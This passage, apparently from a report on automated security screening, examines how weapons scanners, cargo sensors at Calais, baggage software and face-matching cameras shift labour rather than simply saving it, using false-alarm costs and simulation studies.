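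Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Blad that operating the scanners properly takes "an enormous amount of manpower". He argued that states may pay for the equipment at first but leave schools to fund software contracts, maintenance and staff. In IPVM's *Weapon Detectors Won't Stop Planned Attacks, Warns K-12 School Shooting Database Founder*, David Riedman, who founded the database, says that if students move quickly through a scanner, separate trained staff must be ready to isolate anyone who triggers an alert before that person can draw a weapon. A school therefore can't safely base its entrance staffing only on the average number of false alarms.

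Suppliers disagree about the cost of alerts. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Why Security Leaders Are Rethinking the Security Triangle* (2026), Peter Evans, the head of Evolv's rival Xtract One, says that false alerts cost a mid-size site at least $100,000 a year in wasted labour, at wages of $17 to $19 an hour. He also mentions operators receiving 5,950 false alerts a month. If a mid-size site had that many, $100,000 would pay for nearly five minutes on each one. At the 10 to 15 seconds reported by Evolv's customer, the same alerts would cost only about $4,500 a year. Each company has a commercial reason to prefer its own figure, and a buyer can find out which is closer for its site only by timing the checks at its own entrance.

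### What tests of cargo sensors leave out

Machines usually look better in suppliers' tests than in use, partly because the tests leave out differences between operators. *Development of a Cargo Screening Process Simulator* (Siebers, Sherman and Aickelin, 2010) found no benchmarks that covered a whole cargo-screening process, including operators' skill and judgement. Suppliers had tested individual sensors, mostly in laboratories.

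The researchers studied the French port of Calais, where officers check lorries for people trying to reach Britain without papers. More than 900,000 lorries passed through between April 2007 and April 2008, and officers found people in about 0.3% of them. *Modelling and Analysing Cargo Screening Processes* (Siebers, Menachof and colleagues, 2013) gives 0.2% for the same period. Suppliers claimed that their sensors detected close to 100% of hidden people, but this did not match the border agency's experience. Nobody knows how many people the officers missed.

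One sensor at Calais is a probe that measures carbon dioxide, which people breathe out. An officer has to hold it in the lorry long enough to get a reliable reading. When a queue builds up, officers shorten the reading, which causes more misses and false alarms. Tiredness and differences in how officers interpret the result also cause errors. Laboratory testers have no queue of drivers waiting, so they measure how the sensor performs when the user isn't rushed.

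Wood gives off carbon dioxide, so a lorry full of furniture can also trigger a false alarm. While officers search it, they have less time for other lorries, and some of the people hiding in those may get through. A benchmark for a single sensor would count the false alarm but not the people missed in other lorries.

Siebers and colleagues built a computer model of the whole process, in which lorries move from one check to the next. They gave every sensor the same detection rate, raised it from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and simulated a year 20 times at each step. The port detected more people as the sensors improved, but with diminishing returns, because many lorries go through several checks. For example, three independent checks that each catch 80% of hidden people together catch 99.2%. Raising each check to 90% increases the total only to 99.9%.

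This early model left out the operator behaviour that the researchers considered important. It assumed a constant flow of lorries and no congestion, so its officers never had to hurry. A busy hour could weaken every check at once, and three checks would then catch less than the example suggests. If a manager cuts staff because a sensor did well in the laboratory, the queue may grow and the remaining officers may take shorter readings. Some of the apparent saving in labour would then come from less thorough checks.

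### Labour removed and labour moved

Automating a routine check eliminates some work. At Copenhagen airport, for example, one guard watched six passport gates. But automation also moves some work to another desk or time of day, so a count of officers at the checkpoint may not include it.

| System | Work that shrinks | Work that grows |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage software | Viewing bags without an alarm | Judging difficult images, searching flagged bags |
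| Body scanners | Full-body pat-downs | Targeted searches, calibration, testing |
| Face-matching cameras | Looking for wanted people by eye | Watchlist upkeep, adjudication, street stops |
| School weapons scanners | Hand searches, where schools had them | Answering alerts, diverting laptops |

The added work can take officers away from other duties, as when Cannes needed police officers to watch its camera alerts. It can also exceed what a team can handle, as with the 2,632 face-match alerts at the Cardiff football final.

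Staff have to keep watchlists up to date even when the cameras are off. At an illustrative one minute per entry each month, checking the roughly 18,500 entries on the Metropolitan Police's list would take about 308 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs. Without these checks, officers might stop people whose warrants a court had already dealt with.

Body scanners need calibration, maintenance and regular tests with special objects, and regulators may require more of this work than the manufacturer does. ACI World also advises airports to keep testing officers on full-body searches, because some officers did these less well after switching to targeted searches. Passengers who can't or won't use the scanner need another kind of check, and other passengers have questions about the scanner.

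Complaints can take much longer to resolve than the alerts that caused them. Baltimore County's reviewers needed about two minutes to cancel the alert about Taki Allen, but the police response led to a state investigation and new training for every school administrator. A manager who counts only the two minutes will greatly underestimate how much work that alert created.

Fixed tasks like these matter most at quiet sites. Suppose they take four officer-hours a day at one baggage lane for calibration, testing and complaints, again an invented figure. If the lane handles 2,000 bags a day, the work adds about 7 seconds per bag and lowers the break-even alarm rate from 26% to 16%. At 500 bags a day it adds 29 seconds per bag, so the software would take more officer time than it saved even if it never raised an alarm.

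Saving time also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of jobs. At 180 bags an hour and a 5% alarm rate, the software in the example would save about 46 minutes of officer time per hour at each lane, before counting the fixed tasks. But those minutes are scattered between alarms, and someone still has to be ready to search a bag. Airports can cut more posts by having officers in one room view the images from several lanes. For ten such lanes, viewing would fall from five hours of officer time per hour to half an hour, but each lane would still need an officer at its search table.
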